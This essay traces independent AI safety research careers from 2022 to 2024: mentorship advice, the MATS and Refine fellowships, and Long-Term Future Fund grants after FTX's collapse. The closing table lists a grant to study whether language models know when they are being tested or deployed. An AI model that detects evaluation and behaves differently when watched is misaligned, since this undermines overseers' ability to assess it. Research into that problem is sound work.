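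Nanda was also well prepared. He did three internships at organisations working on AI safety, none of which really suited him, and then joined Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, at Anthropic. He wrote in the paper that without the mentorship there, the investigation "would never have happened".

The study became a spotlight paper at ICLR, and he joined DeepMind's interpretability team. But 80,000 Hours reports that he thinks he got lucky and doesn't recommend independent work for everyone. Part of the luck, according to his own review of the project, was that he had chosen, half by accident, a question that people already cared about for other reasons and that was unusually easy to answer with his methods. The paper also spread widely on Twitter, which he thinks did more than the conference to make people aware of it.

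His case shows that in 2022 a trained person could do excellent experimental work without an employer. It doesn't show how often this happened, since few people write up failed solo projects.

### What favours teams and what favours individuals

How much a team helps depends largely on which model is being studied. Nanda's network had just over 200,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest model he said he had looked inside had 70 billion, about 300,000 times as many. Training or repeatedly querying a model of that size takes a lot of money. Even preparing data can be expensive. According to *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, building a single dataset for some papers used much of a MATS fellow's computing allowance.

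Large models also take more engineering, though AI agents now do much of the coding. A study needs checks beyond its central finding, too. In the grokking paper, for example, co-authors repeated the analysis with other random starting points, network designs and prime numbers. One person could have done all this, but would have had less time for the next idea.

Only companies can give researchers access to unreleased models. Nanda thought that this access and the companies' computing power mattered much less for interpretability than for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. He said you can't do scalable oversight research without cutting-edge models. David Krueger, an academic who has led his own AI safety group, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers believe they have to work in industry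 to study the best models. But the article points out that access varies even inside the companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

A supervisor helps with research on almost any topic, and especially with choosing the topic. Nanda says he badly underrated the value of learning from Olah.

People working alone also benefited when companies and academic groups released the parameters of many language models, which anyone could download and examine. The software was free, and the grokking paper used only standard open-source tools. Experiments also helped isolated researchers find their own mistakes. Nanda, for instance, could delete a frequency and immediately see whether the network still worked.

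This kind of correction has limits, as the history of multiplication shows. The earlier researchers measured the frequencies correctly, but they could not have discovered that they were using the wrong waves by taking more measurements of the same kind. They needed someone to suggest a different approach to the problem. Nanda warns that it is very easy to fool yourself in interpretability, and a colleague may notice this sooner than you would by running another experiment.

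### Had private research made independent work ineffective?

In January 2023, the month the grokking paper came out, a forum post argued that most independent safety research was already pointless. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research...* starts from the observation that AI developers were becoming more secretive. MIRI had kept its research private by default for over four years, and OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work. The post gives two reasons why this would hurt outsiders:

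- They study outdated models, so their results may not apply to larger or differently designed ones.
- They can't see safety research that companies have done but not published, so they may repeat it.

The post concludes that safety researchers without access to private research could do little effective work safely. Its proposed remedy builds on an idea from *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, an earlier post about sharing sensitive work. Companies would let outsiders see their private research if the outsiders kept it confidential and accepted limits on publishing, but would not pay or manage them. The author expected mostly independent researchers to join, because academics need to publish, and suspected that some of these researchers were independent because they were less committed or less able. The author also thought each new member would add to the risk of leaks.

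The worry about outdated models is partly testable. Nanda's best example of a finding that carried over from small models to much larger ones is the induction head, a part of a language model that helps it continue repeated text. If "Neel Nanda" has already appeared several times, the induction head looks back from a new "Neel" to what followed it before, and predicts "Nanda". Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in a model with two layers, then in models with up to 13 billion parameters. He later found them in DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. Chinchilla wasn't public, so Nanda could look inside it only because he worked at DeepMind. An outsider might have made the original discovery, but could have tested it only up to the largest model they could download.

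The author conceded that toy models might still offer fairly easy discoveries. One reader replied that there were plenty, and that toy models could answer some general questions, such as how a network trades off storing more information against keeping different pieces from interfering. This is plausible, but the modular addition results are a reason for caution. If training settings alone can change the method a tiny network learns, a finding has to be checked on each new kind of model. Nanda complained about people who write detailed proposals for toy models without a step to check the results on real ones.

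It is much harder to test whether outsiders repeat hidden work, because nobody outside a company can count its unpublished findings. Companies continued to withhold research. A reader commenting on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 analysis, wrote that none of the labs published most of their research on making language models more capable. The labs were often more open about safety. Nanda's study relied on methods that Anthropic had published, and in 2023 he said that his team at DeepMind worked mostly on open models and tried to share what it could. Repeating a company's private result also has some value if it makes the result public.

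The argument was wrong as a general claim in January 2023, and the grokking paper is a good counterexample. The argument was much stronger for scalable oversight and other topics that depend on the newest models, but even there it applied to anyone working outside an AI company, whether alone or in a team. A university group or nonprofit without access to those models would have had the same problem, while an independent researcher could have avoided it with a contract that gave them access.

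## 2022 to 2023: Advisers begin to recommend mentors and programmes

In guides and essays for newcomers between June 2022 and November 2023, career advisers usually recommended a mentor, a job or a programme over working alone. Their main reason was that beginners learn slowly without supervision. They made little use of the argument about secret research.

### A mentor, then a doctorate, then working alone

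About six months after Wentworth's guide, Charlie Rogers-Smith published *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). He had copied parts of it from seven other people, including Nanda and Gleave, so it gives a fair idea of what experienced researchers were telling newcomers that summer. The guide sorts jobs by whether a person leads or contributes to projects, and by whether the research is empirical or theoretical. It lists working independently as an option only for people who lead theoretical projects. For contributors to theoretical projects, Rogers-Smith knew of just one employer, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano directed.

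A newcomer to conceptual research had almost no junior jobs to apply for. Rogers-Smith thought working under a strong conceptual researcher was probably their best option, with a good doctorate second and independent work third. This ranking was tentative, and he apologised several times for how little he knew about theoretical research. He thought a mentor was important because he didn't really know how else people should get into conceptual research, but conceptual mentors were especially scarce. He also warned that theoretical work gives poor feedback, so researchers need good judgement and a strong knowledge of alignment to avoid drifting into unhelpful theory.

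He didn't discourage people from trying. He thought they applied for funding too rarely, and suggested the LTFF as the default. He listed independent alignment research, time to study, a therapist and a nice laptop among the things it might pay for. But he had burned out while trying to work on alignment, and warned that a lot of people don't thrive without structure.

### Hobbhahn's paradox

Marius Hobbhahn published *Some advice on independent research* on 8 November 2022. He had been doing independent research alongside a doctorate for about a year, had enjoyed it, and was about to take six months off from the doctorate to work on AI safety full time.

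He argues that independent researchers have to set an agenda, know how to do research, keep going without a boss, and find and correct their own mistakes. People usually learn these skills from a supervisor in a doctorate or a company team, and working alone doesn't ensure that they learn them. People who already have the skills can often get a job at an existing institution, while those who lack them will probably do weak or inefficient research alone unless they have a mentor or unusual talent. He concludes that there seems to be little reason to work independently in either case.

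Hobbhahn called this a "perceived paradox" because he thought there were many exceptions. He described five situations in which independent research makes sense:

- The research is a side project, or helps someone change fields. Master's and doctoral students already have some research skills, so Hobbhahn considered them the most obvious candidates for a spell of less than a year.
- No existing group treats the person's agenda as a priority. Hobbhahn's example was Wentworth, and he thought Nanda was on a similar path. He wanted such people to become mentors sooner or later, since an agenda that is new and good enough to fund is probably worth more than one person's time.
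- The person doesn't want a full-time job, perhaps because they want to spend more time with their family.
- Existing institutions don't have enough positions. Hobbhahn hoped this would be temporary.
- The person wants to stay independent for some other reason, such as research freedom or living in a particular place. Byrnes commented that this had been his own reason.

Hobbhahn thought people should first decide whether their goal was research, which aims to find something new, or upskilling, which aims to make them better at research. When he advised people considering independent research, they often realised during the conversation that they would rather understand and replicate existing work. A commenter called Jozdien had instead started by trying to do something entirely original, without the background to know what was new or which parts would be hard, and then got discouraged and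 put off doing more for a long time.

The distinction weakens the paradox. If someone can't yet do good research, that is a reason to expect weak results from six months alone, but they might still learn a lot. They then have to prove what they learned, because independent research doesn't end with a certificate as a degree does. As Hobbhahn put it, you "basically have to make the certificate yourself".

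### How a solo grant fades out

Hobbhahn also guessed how a typical solo project goes. Someone gets excited about alignment, has an idea and writes a proposal. A funder with general knowledge of the field finds it plausible and gives them a grant. They make some progress, then hit obstacles that are bigger than they first seemed. They cut the project down, find it still too ambitious, and pick out a small part of the original question. They make some progress on this, but the money is running out, so they publish what they have. Readers are kind about it, but the researcher is privately disappointed and moves on to something else.

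Nobody had counted how many grants ended this way, but the account explains how independent research could disappoint people even though no single step was a disaster. In a doctorate or a company, a supervisor might have told the researcher to drop the project early. Someone working alone has to make that decision themselves, find their own critics and collaborators, and set their own deadlines. Hobbhahn thought many people didn't realise they could do this, or were too scared to.

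He suggested writing a plan of two or three pages, asking somebody more senior whether it was worth doing, and committing from the start to publish the result, even if nothing worked. He also recommended looking for collaborators and applying to programmes such as SERI MATS (as MATS was then called) and AI Safety Camp, even if the chance of getting in seemed low. He thought joining a programme was almost surely better than working alone if the interests overlapped. He still considered independent research important, but he worried that it would become the "one-size-fits-all solution" whenever institutions ran out of room, and that people who had a bad time would leave the field.

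### Were there jobs to get?

The claim that capable independent researchers can get hired holds only if organisations have vacancies and want the same research done. Hobbhahn's own experience did not fit this claim well. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he said that he had applied to five or six AI safety organisations in the late summer of 2022, a few months before he wrote about the paradox. He put his chance at each between 5 and 20%, and his chance of at least one offer at roughly 50%. He reached the final stages at several but received no offers. He had planned to do independent research and upskilling if every organisation turned him down.

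Hobbhahn thought the organisations had chosen correctly, because the people they hired were clearly better suited to the jobs. That may be true, but someone who comes second for a job can still do good research.

By September 2023 he had founded Apollo Research and was rejecting applicants himself. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), he guessed that there was 2 to 20 times as much talent as there were places. The lower figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting a job, and even that estimate means half of them had no place. The higher figure counts people who could contribute within half a year with decent mentoring. He had no solid method for these estimates, and admitted that having just founded an organisation biased him about whether the world needed more of them.

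This only partly refutes the claim. Contributing to someone else's project is easier than setting an agenda, and Hobbhahn wrote that people with experience leading research typically got hired by the big labs. His argument was probably right about them, but not about the larger group who could have done useful work under someone else's direction.

There is also reason to doubt that organisations wanted the same agendas. According to Rogers-Smith, most researchers thought that most alignment research other than their own was somewhere between useless and harmful, so a strong researcher with an unusual idea could easily fail to find an employer who wanted it. Hobbhahn hadn't overlooked the two assumptions, which correspond to two of his five exceptions. But he presented a lack of jobs as an exception, when by his later estimate it was the normal situation.

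The advice to join a programme ran into the same problem. In a comment under *AI safety field building projects I'd like to see*, a reader recalled asking a MATS organiser about setting up a competitor at MIT. The organiser said only one of the two could survive, because only about 15 people were capable of this kind of mentoring. Hobbhahn wrote in 2023 that MATS and similar programmes had to reject a lot of great people. The advice was sound and applying took little effort, but many who followed it would still have ended up on their own.

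Hobbhahn also came to think less of solo work. In November 2022 he wanted to help people do it better, but ten months later he called it a "temporary solution for a small subset of people" and a "band-aid". This partly reflects tighter funding. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were large donors to AI safety, collapsed the week he published the earlier essay, and by September 2023 the LTFF was short of money. But he had also gone from looking for a job to hiring people, and had been through MATS, which he said helped him a lot even though he had already done independent research.

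### Ngo tells newcomers to run experiments

In May 2023 Richard Ngo, whose doctoral studies the LTFF had supported, published *AGI safety career advice*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the thinking that people can.) Ngo told people with little research experience that their main priority should be to find the best mentor possible. Most of the best mentors weren't working on alignment, so he suggested looking outside the field too, for instance in a professor's research group. He advised anyone starting a doctorate to check that the supervisor would be excited about a topic relevant to alignment.

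Ngo's second piece of advice, "You'll need to get hands-on", went further than Rogers-Smith's or Hobbhahn's. Even people who preferred theory should plan to work with AI models regularly and learn to code. Ngo met many junior researchers who wanted to do conceptual research, and told them to assume it was useless until it "cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", which they would have to do themselves. The main exception was threat modelling, working out how AI might cause a catastrophe, but he found most of that too vague as well. He thought a senior researcher with intuitions from experiments could perhaps step back and think mainly about high-level solutions, but junior researchers couldn't plan on doing so.

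Ngo put learning to do experiments ahead of studying the field's ideas for most people who had chosen alignment and weren't already machine learning researchers. With first-year university mathematics, they could start by following an interpretability guide by Nanda or replicating published papers.

Ngo's list of research that newcomers overrated included Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts. This was quite a change from 2021, when newcomers could take Wentworth's career as a model. Ngo objected to beginners producing informal arguments that they had no plan to test or prove, not to theory as such. He was excited about mathematical work by Christiano and Kosoy and thought even partial successes there could be a big deal, although he wasn't optimistic about any one direction and thought the work took exceptional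 mathematical skill.

He also wrote that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and that anyone excited about working alone should try it, but on topics where they would quickly find out whether they were making progress. He considered interpretability much easier to do outside the companies than scalable oversight.

### A reply from someone working alone

An independent researcher wrote a long reply to Ngo's post. They had left their job the year before, spent six months learning, and then started empirical research alone. After hearing Ngo talk at a conference about the shortage of mentors, they had taken some pride in not depending on one.

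All the same, they found it "really weird" that the alignment community was so keen on independent research. They thought it was unusual to expect people to be productive alone, and suspected that most would get more done in a group. They thought the community favoured independent research because it admired agency, the ability to decide what you want and how to get it. They guessed that employers admired agency too, so this wasn't much of a reason to avoid having an employer. Still, working alone had taught them a lot and created many opportunities, though they didn't have strong evidence that the research itself was any good.

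Much of their advice was about how to make up for not having colleagues. They helped with open-source interpretability software, and recommended asking good engineers how they worked, because there were more good engineers than research mentors. They also role-played meetings between an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no attachment to the project, and took notes. GPT-4 could play any of the four roles.

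They also expected that people who discovered how hard it was to work without feedback would move towards empirical topics, especially interpretability, which had ready-made tools and could be done on a small scale. If they were right, the shortage of mentors was one reason solo researchers took up experiments.

### What 80,000 Hours recommended

In July 2023, 80,000 Hours published a new career review of AI safety research. It lists the usual workplaces as "major AI labs, in academia, or in independent nonprofits", and doesn't mention self-employment among them. It says many people find learning independently fairly tough, but this refers to studying before they are ready to do research. The review also notes that there are fewer jobs in theoretical research, and suggests leading empirical research first as one way in.

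The earlier *AI safety researcher career review* already recommended a doctorate in machine learning for researchers and a master's degree or training in industry for engineers, so the later advice was not a change of mind. The earlier review also referred readers who knew the field well to Rogers-Smith's guide. 80,000 Hours doesn't seem to have recommended solo work as the usual route in either version. Part of the apparent shift between 2021 and 2023 comes from comparing Wentworth, who wrote for people who wanted to be independent, with advisers who wrote for everybody.

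The advisers weren't independent of each other either, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusions separately. Rogers-Smith got feedback from Gleave, Nanda, Ngo and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whose advice he had also copied. Gleave and Shah then reviewed the article for 80,000 Hours, and Rogers-Smith helped with it. Hobbhahn is the clearest case of one person growing more negative.

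### How much of the caution came from the turn to experiments

Most of the new caution applied to conceptual research at least as much as to experiments. Advisers most often cited the shortage of mentors, which the LTFF's managers had worried about in 2020, before the empirical turn. The shortage probably hurt conceptual researchers more, since they could not check their ideas with experiments.

Advisers also recommended programmes to conceptual researchers from early on. In June 2022, Rogers-Smith suggested MATS, then called the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, as a way for people to find out whether conceptual research suited them. Wentworth, one of the best-known independent researchers, mentored many of its participants that year, with great results according to Hobbhahn.

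The change in research methods was a major reason only for Ngo. Rogers-Smith had no strong view on which kind of research was more valuable, and thought most people saw good work to do in both. Hobbhahn's paradox does not depend on the turn to experiments. That turn probably mattered more because it created jobs. Labs and nonprofits hired people to carry out empirical projects that others had proposed, while theoretical research offered few comparable jobs. Newcomers who learned to run experiments had more places to apply, so working alone looked worse by comparison, even if it was no harder than before.

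The personal risks were also much the same for both kinds of research. Hobbhahn wrote that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take these risks. He also thought women were less willing than men to accept them, but had only anecdotal evidence. The financial sacrifice could be large. According to 80,000 Hours, the median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, more than twice what Wentworth expected to make in 2021. Rogers-Smith expected conceptual researchers to gain fewer transferable skills and less credibility outside alignment, which would make their gamble somewhat bigger.

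In a forum discussion not long after FTX collapsed, a researcher at the nonprofit FAR AI wrote that a few years of failed solo work look bad on a CV, whereas even a mediocre doctorate ends with a title. Another commenter replied that grants for independent alignment research were still easier to get than places on many doctoral programmes, which often accept fewer than one applicant in ten. They were more concerned that if those grants disappeared, people might join AI companies even when it wasn't the best choice for them.

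## 2022 to 2024: Fellowships give solo researchers mentors and a next step

MATS, which Rogers-Smith and Hobbhahn both suggested to newcomers in 2022, began as training for conceptual researchers. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a six-week trial with Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. SERI asked discussion leaders on an AI safety course to recommend candidates, whom it then interviewed. It paid participants to spend ten hours a week working through Hubinger's reading list and to explain and extend an existing piece of research, usually a forum post. Hubinger read the results and decided who would go on to two months of original research.

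By the "alignment theory" in the original name, ML Alignment Theory Scholars, the organisers meant reasoning from first principles "rather than running actual experiments", and they wanted to help people get from a reading group to a job. So this fellowship, at least, wasn't originally a response to the cost of experiments. But its fellows soon turned to experiments like much of the field. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, about a third of that cohort's final projects tested or demonstrated what AI models can do, and a fifth were about mechanistic interpretability. By 2026 the word "theory" had gone from the name, which Ryan Kidd, the head of MATS, gives as Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. (MATS still has a theory track.)

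### How a cohort ran

In its call for a second cohort that summer, SERI (2022) said it believed that working one to one with a mentor was the quickest way to learn conceptual research, and that many people got less from reading alone. It also believed that most potential researchers had enough talent but lacked mentors, people to discuss research with, a reliable income or a willingness to take risks. Someone working alone on a short grant would face most of these problems too.

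Fellows gave up some freedom in return. For the first few months, SERI generally preferred them to work on their mentor's agenda instead of their own.

Running a fellowship cost far more than making a few personal grants. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records three grants for the second cohort, totalling $1,008,127, about twice what the LTFF gave out in its whole November 2020 round. Each fellow could receive $22,000 in two instalments, and SERI also covered housing, an office and other expenses.

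Each mentor wrote their own application questions and chose their own fellows. SERI considered mentors' time so scarce that it would rather reject a strong applicant than accept a weak one. In summer 2023, 461 people applied, 69 got a place in the initial training, and 60 of those went on to do research with 15 mentors. One mentor took nobody because none of the applications met their standard. For the following winter, Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability and show their progress.

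SERI had six mentors for summer 2022. For the next cohort, SERI (2022) listed 17, including Wentworth and Nanda.

The main research phase, held in Berkeley, lasted eight weeks at first and ten by early 2024. In the 2023 cohort, about a quarter of fellows had full control over their research direction. Another quarter chose a project from a list or worked on one their mentor had picked, and the rest were somewhere in between. Halfway through, each fellow wrote a plan explaining which danger from AI their research addressed, how it might help and what they would do next. At the end, each gave a ten-minute talk.

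Mentors often had only an hour or two a week for each fellow. They also helped decide who could continue, which gave fellows a reason to hide problems from them. MATS therefore employed coaches who didn't share what fellows told them with anyone evaluating the fellows. It later asked fellows who had used the coaching in 2023 what size of grant would have been as valuable to them. The median answer was $750 and the average was $3,705, including one answer of $40,000 that the respondent confirmed was intentional.

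That winter MATS turned the coaches into research managers. They met fellows regularly to ask about progress, obstacles and computing needs and, if the fellow agreed, told the mentors what they learned.

### Preparation for working alone

MATS's stated aim was to prepare fellows to work independently, join an organisation or found one. The research plan also served as material for a grant application, and a grantmaker from the LTFF held a workshop on how the fund made decisions. At the start of the summer 2023 programme, 70% of fellows felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 80% felt confident.

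Many fellows might have worked alone anyway. When MATS asked its 2023 fellows what they would probably have done that summer without the program, half named independent research and almost as many named independent study (they could give more than one answer). So MATS took in many people who were already heading for solo work, gave them a few months of company and advice, and sent some of them back to it with a better grant application. Not every new fellow, then, should be counted as someone who left the solo path.

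Kidd thinks the alternative to such programmes is much worse, because junior researchers would have to find their own grants, settle near other researchers and email possible mentors in the hope of a reply. Kidd also says that MATS rejects many very proficient researchers and engineers who can't find better options, and gives independent research as an example of a worse option for them.

The head of a fellowship has an obvious interest in thinking this. But all 17 of the 2023 fellows who answered an optional question about it said they would have spent the summer less usefully without MATS, and eight of them said "much less usefully". Fellows who regretted coming may not have answered.

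### Refine

Adam Shimi, who had received an LTFF grant in 2021 to work independently, thought MATS fellows were learning to continue somebody else's line of research, and wanted more people who would start their own. In 2022 Shimi set up Refine, a three-month programme at Conjecture, an AI company in London.

Shimi agreed that beginners couldn't easily do this alone. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* points out that the Alignment Forum gave even established researchers little feedback. The main alternative was to ask other researchers, but newcomers usually didn't know any.

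Conjecture offered fellows housing, a desk and about $3,000 a month after tax, and left them free to ignore both the company's research and Shimi's. They would spend the first month discussing existing approaches and the assumptions behind them. They would spend the remaining two months inventing and testing ideas, discarding most of them, until each fellow had one that deserved funding for another six months.

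Five people took part in Refine. Afterwards, two were pursuing their own ideas, which weren't radically different from existing ones, and a third was still working on an idea. The fourth had found a way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the outcome as zero out of five against the original target and announced in November 2022 that there were no plans for another cohort.

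Shimi had set an extremely high target, hoping to produce more people like Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes, and was judging the results only a few weeks after the programme ended. The five fellows had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all of them said they would highly recommend Refine. Shimi also blamed how Refine chose fellows. It had advertised mostly within the same online communities as everyone else, and hadn't selected hard enough for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research.

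One cohort of five is too small to show that people can't be taught to set their own agendas. Refine ended partly because Shimi preferred to do research and thought MATS was doing a great job of training conceptual researchers. Still, Refine's closure removed a programme designed specifically to produce independent researchers. A reader pointed out that MATS had a different purpose: it gave every fellow a mentor and didn't emphasise radically new agendas. Shimi replied that MATS was adopting some of Refine's ideas, but doubted that it would reach people from very different backgrounds.

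### Four more months, on the fellow's own grant

Many MATS fellows felt that they had only just built up momentum by the end of the ten weeks, and were far from having publishable results. The extension phase let some of them continue for about four months. In autumn 2023, 33 fellows applied for it and MATS accepted 25.

MATS published a detailed report on the next extension, which officially ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Fifty people applied and 36 got in. They needed:

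- an endorsement from their mentor
- a good research plan, which former fellows and other contractors reviewed
- their own funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy.

Fellows normally had to win a personal grant before they could join the extension. Forty-two members of the cohort applied to the LTFF for one, and 30 succeeded. Another five already had a grant they could use. MATS treated a funder's decision as an outside opinion on the quality of the research, and funders could see that a mentor had already chosen the applicant.

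The LTFF's acceptance rate for these fellows was 71%, compared with about one in six for all its applicants in 2020. This doesn't show how much MATS had improved their chances, because the fellows had already passed a very competitive selection and some might have won a grant without it. But a fellowship was evidently a good position from which to seek funding for independent research in 2024.

During the extension, fellows were independent researchers in most respects. They had no employer and lived on grants, and those who used the London office received individual bills for it. They were less independent in choosing topics, because most were finishing projects they had begun under a mentor, and that mentor had to support their application.

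MATS added a research manager, some continued contact with the mentor, and a community. About 45% of the fellows signed up for a shared office in London, the London Initiative for Safe AI, and 11% for one in Berkeley. Fellows in London could go to talks and visit Google DeepMind. Foreigners could also stay there more easily, because they could get a visa for up to six months of independent research, while visits to the United States were usually limited to three months.

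The remaining 45% worked remotely, mostly because of visas or personal circumstances, and MATS didn't usually pay for them to have an office elsewhere. They still had a research manager, but their working days must have been quite similar to those of other people living on a grant.

Mentors also had less time for fellows than in the main programme, which is partly why fellows found research managers more helpful during the extension. Some fellows felt isolated. Former fellows advised their successors to find collaborators early, plan for a mentor who might be absent, and approach people in the office even if it felt awkward.

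Still, everyone worked full time and nobody dropped out. About 75% published a paper, a blog post or some code. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the disappointed solo researcher in Hobbhahn's account also publishes something when the money runs out. By their own assessment, a third of the fellows fell short of their goals, a third met them and a third exceeded them.

Conference papers are a stricter measure, but MATS reports two different figures. In the summary, 57% of those who published had a paper accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all fellows. In the main text, 57% of the whole cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper. Even the lower figure seems good for people at this stage, though it would be more informative if MATS had also reported outcomes for rejected applicants.

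### Where the extension led

MATS followed up 18 of the 36 fellows about five months after the extension. Most figures in its report are percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Situation in late 2024 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| Doctorate | 4 | 22% |
| Job at an organisation | 1 or 3 | 6% or 17% |
| No job | 3 | 17% |
| Co-founded an organisation | 1 | 6% |
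| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 | 6% |

The figure for jobs is uncertain because MATS reports two different numbers: 6% working at technical safety organisations in the summary, and about 17% who had found work at "established orgs" in the main text. The outcomes add up to 18 people only with the higher figure, since the lower one leaves two unaccounted for. Those two may not have worked on safety, because at least one person in the follow-up had joined a frontier lab in a technical role unrelated to safety.

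MATS says most fellows were aiming to join a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Several had tried, and at least one of them was unemployed. Earlier that year, mentors had thought that 23 of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the mentors, because the year wasn't over and anyone who got a good job straight after the main programme had no reason to apply for the extension. For the same reason, the table probably understates the career prospects of MATS fellows in general.

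Few people ended up with their first or second choice of career. Starting or continuing a doctorate seems to have been easier than getting a job in AI safety, and two people who had wanted to do a doctorate were doing one. Of those who wanted to join a safety organisation, MATS identified one who had clearly succeeded, and that person thought they probably wouldn't have done so without MATS.

### The 2024 alumni survey

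The results of an earlier survey were more favourable. In the first half of 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were doing. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, including on safety teams at frontier labs, and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. These alumni had more time to find work than the extension fellows, and some had never needed an extension.

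As the founders of MATS had expected, fellows valued mentorship, which 72% of respondents called the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part. Even more, 82%, said the same about the other fellows. Someone working alone lacks both mentors and peers, and it is much easier to give them a desk among other researchers than an hour a week with one of a few dozen mentors. Almost half of the alumni said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators, slightly more than the share who wanted job recommendations.

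One respondent had found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and said that the people they met through MATS had helped them enormously. Another had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints, and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. These were the only two such comments that MATS published, so we don't know how common either experience was. They do match the reports of the extension fellows, since most of those considering independent research worried about its stability.

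Several alumni moved from research to founding organisations. MATS lists Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval, and one respondent wrote that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without the programme. Founders stop being independent researchers, but they often wanted to pursue their own agenda, and they create jobs for others.

### A career or a wait for a job

Both surveys are too small and too selective to give a reliable estimate of the share of people working independently. The follow-up covered 18 of the cohort's 36 members, and six of those 18 were working independently. Depending on what the other 18 were doing, the share for the whole cohort could be from 17% to 67%. The alumni survey covers more people but leaves almost the same range, from 13% to 67%, because more than half of the alumni didn't answer.

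The real figures were probably not near either extreme, but the surveys could err in either direction. People may be keener to report a good job than a bad year, but those still looking for work have more reason to keep in touch with MATS. Unless someone appears in both surveys, at least 27 people were doing independent research after a fellowship in 2024. People were still taking the independent path, and a good mentor and a competitive programme didn't always lead to a job.

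For the extension fellows, independent research looks more like a wait for a job than a chosen career. Almost all of the 16 who answered a survey near the end of the extension gave an existing organisation as their first or second choice. Months later, several were still doing independent research while they looked for a permanent position. In 2020, Gleave had described such grants as a bridge for people who weren't quite ready to be hired. MATS considered the three people without jobs a partial failure on its part and planned more career coaching, but it didn't describe the six independent researchers as a failure.

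The alumni survey is harder to interpret. Its respondents had finished the main programme between several months and two years earlier, so if they were waiting for jobs, some had waited a long time. At least one seems instead to have planned to pursue about ten project ideas independently, starting with the quickest. The survey would be easier to interpret if MATS had reported how many of the independent researchers had applied for jobs, and whether they would have accepted one. The two explanations can also apply to the same person at different times. Someone might take a grant after a few rejections, find that they like choosing their own questions, and stop applying.

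The wait could be long because organisations, like the fellowships, were short of supervisors. Gleave had expected jobs to start outgrowing the supply of new people within three to seven years. In late 2025, five years after that prediction, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that AI safety organisations still had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones, so they hired very selectively and excluded promising people.

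## 2022 to 2026: The main funder of individuals narrows its grants and closes

Because organisations hired so selectively, many people who finished a fellowship needed a grant to continue their research, and the LTFF was the obvious place to apply. Linch Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, reported that the fund grew from 34 grants in 2020 to about 250 in 2022, worth roughly $10 million. Nearly 30% of all the money the LTFF ever gave out was granted in 2022.

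### After FTX

Some of the funding that was easy to get in 2022 came from FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund. Its regranting programme gave budgets to people outside its staff and let them choose what to support. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) remembered the period as "freewheeling". The programme ended when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and people who might have got money from a regranter had to ask one of the remaining funders.

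By September 2023 the LTFF was unusually short of money, partly because of FTX's collapse. The fund also attributed the shortage to the large number of MATS fellows who wanted to continue the research they had started. Their applications were urgent and better than usual. This must have made grants harder for others to get, since someone applying from home with a few forum posts was now competing with people who had spent months under an experienced researcher and left with a research plan.

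The managers raised their bar for funding. They held on to some applications that would have passed only the old bar, in case more donations came in, and tried to interest other funders in them. According to Zhang, the typical applicant waited about a month for an answer, but the average wait was about two months. A critic found that average alarming because it presumably included many easy decisions. A researcher who has no salary and is living on the last of a grant may have to take another job during such a delay.

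A reader asked why Open Philanthropy, which was much richer, didn't fund the good projects the LTFF couldn't afford. One fund manager replied that Open Philanthropy wasn't set up to make so many small grants. The LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. Another manager guessed that Open Philanthropy's teams for long-term risks made a similar number, each 10 to 20 times as large. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker, speaking personally, added that only one person there worked full time on technical AI safety grants and that it had no open call for such research. The grantmaker warned readers not to conclude that a project was bad just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. At least in 2023, then, the largest funder had probably never considered most of the independent researchers it didn't fund.

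Another funder appeared in the summer of 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, published *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, which announced a fast grant round open to individuals. Most of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also distributes Tallinn's money, put the recommended grants at $9.62 million, nearly as much as the LTFF had given in all of 2022. Lightspeed didn't run again the next year. Lightcone had trouble paying for its administration, and FTX was suing Lightcone.

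### Grants just above or below the bar

Around the end of 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine examples of grants it had narrowly made or narrowly refused in the previous six months. It had changed the details to protect applicants. Four were for technical AI safety:

| Project | Total | Duration | Per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research on whether language models know when they are being tested or deployed | $60,000 | 6 months | $10,000 |
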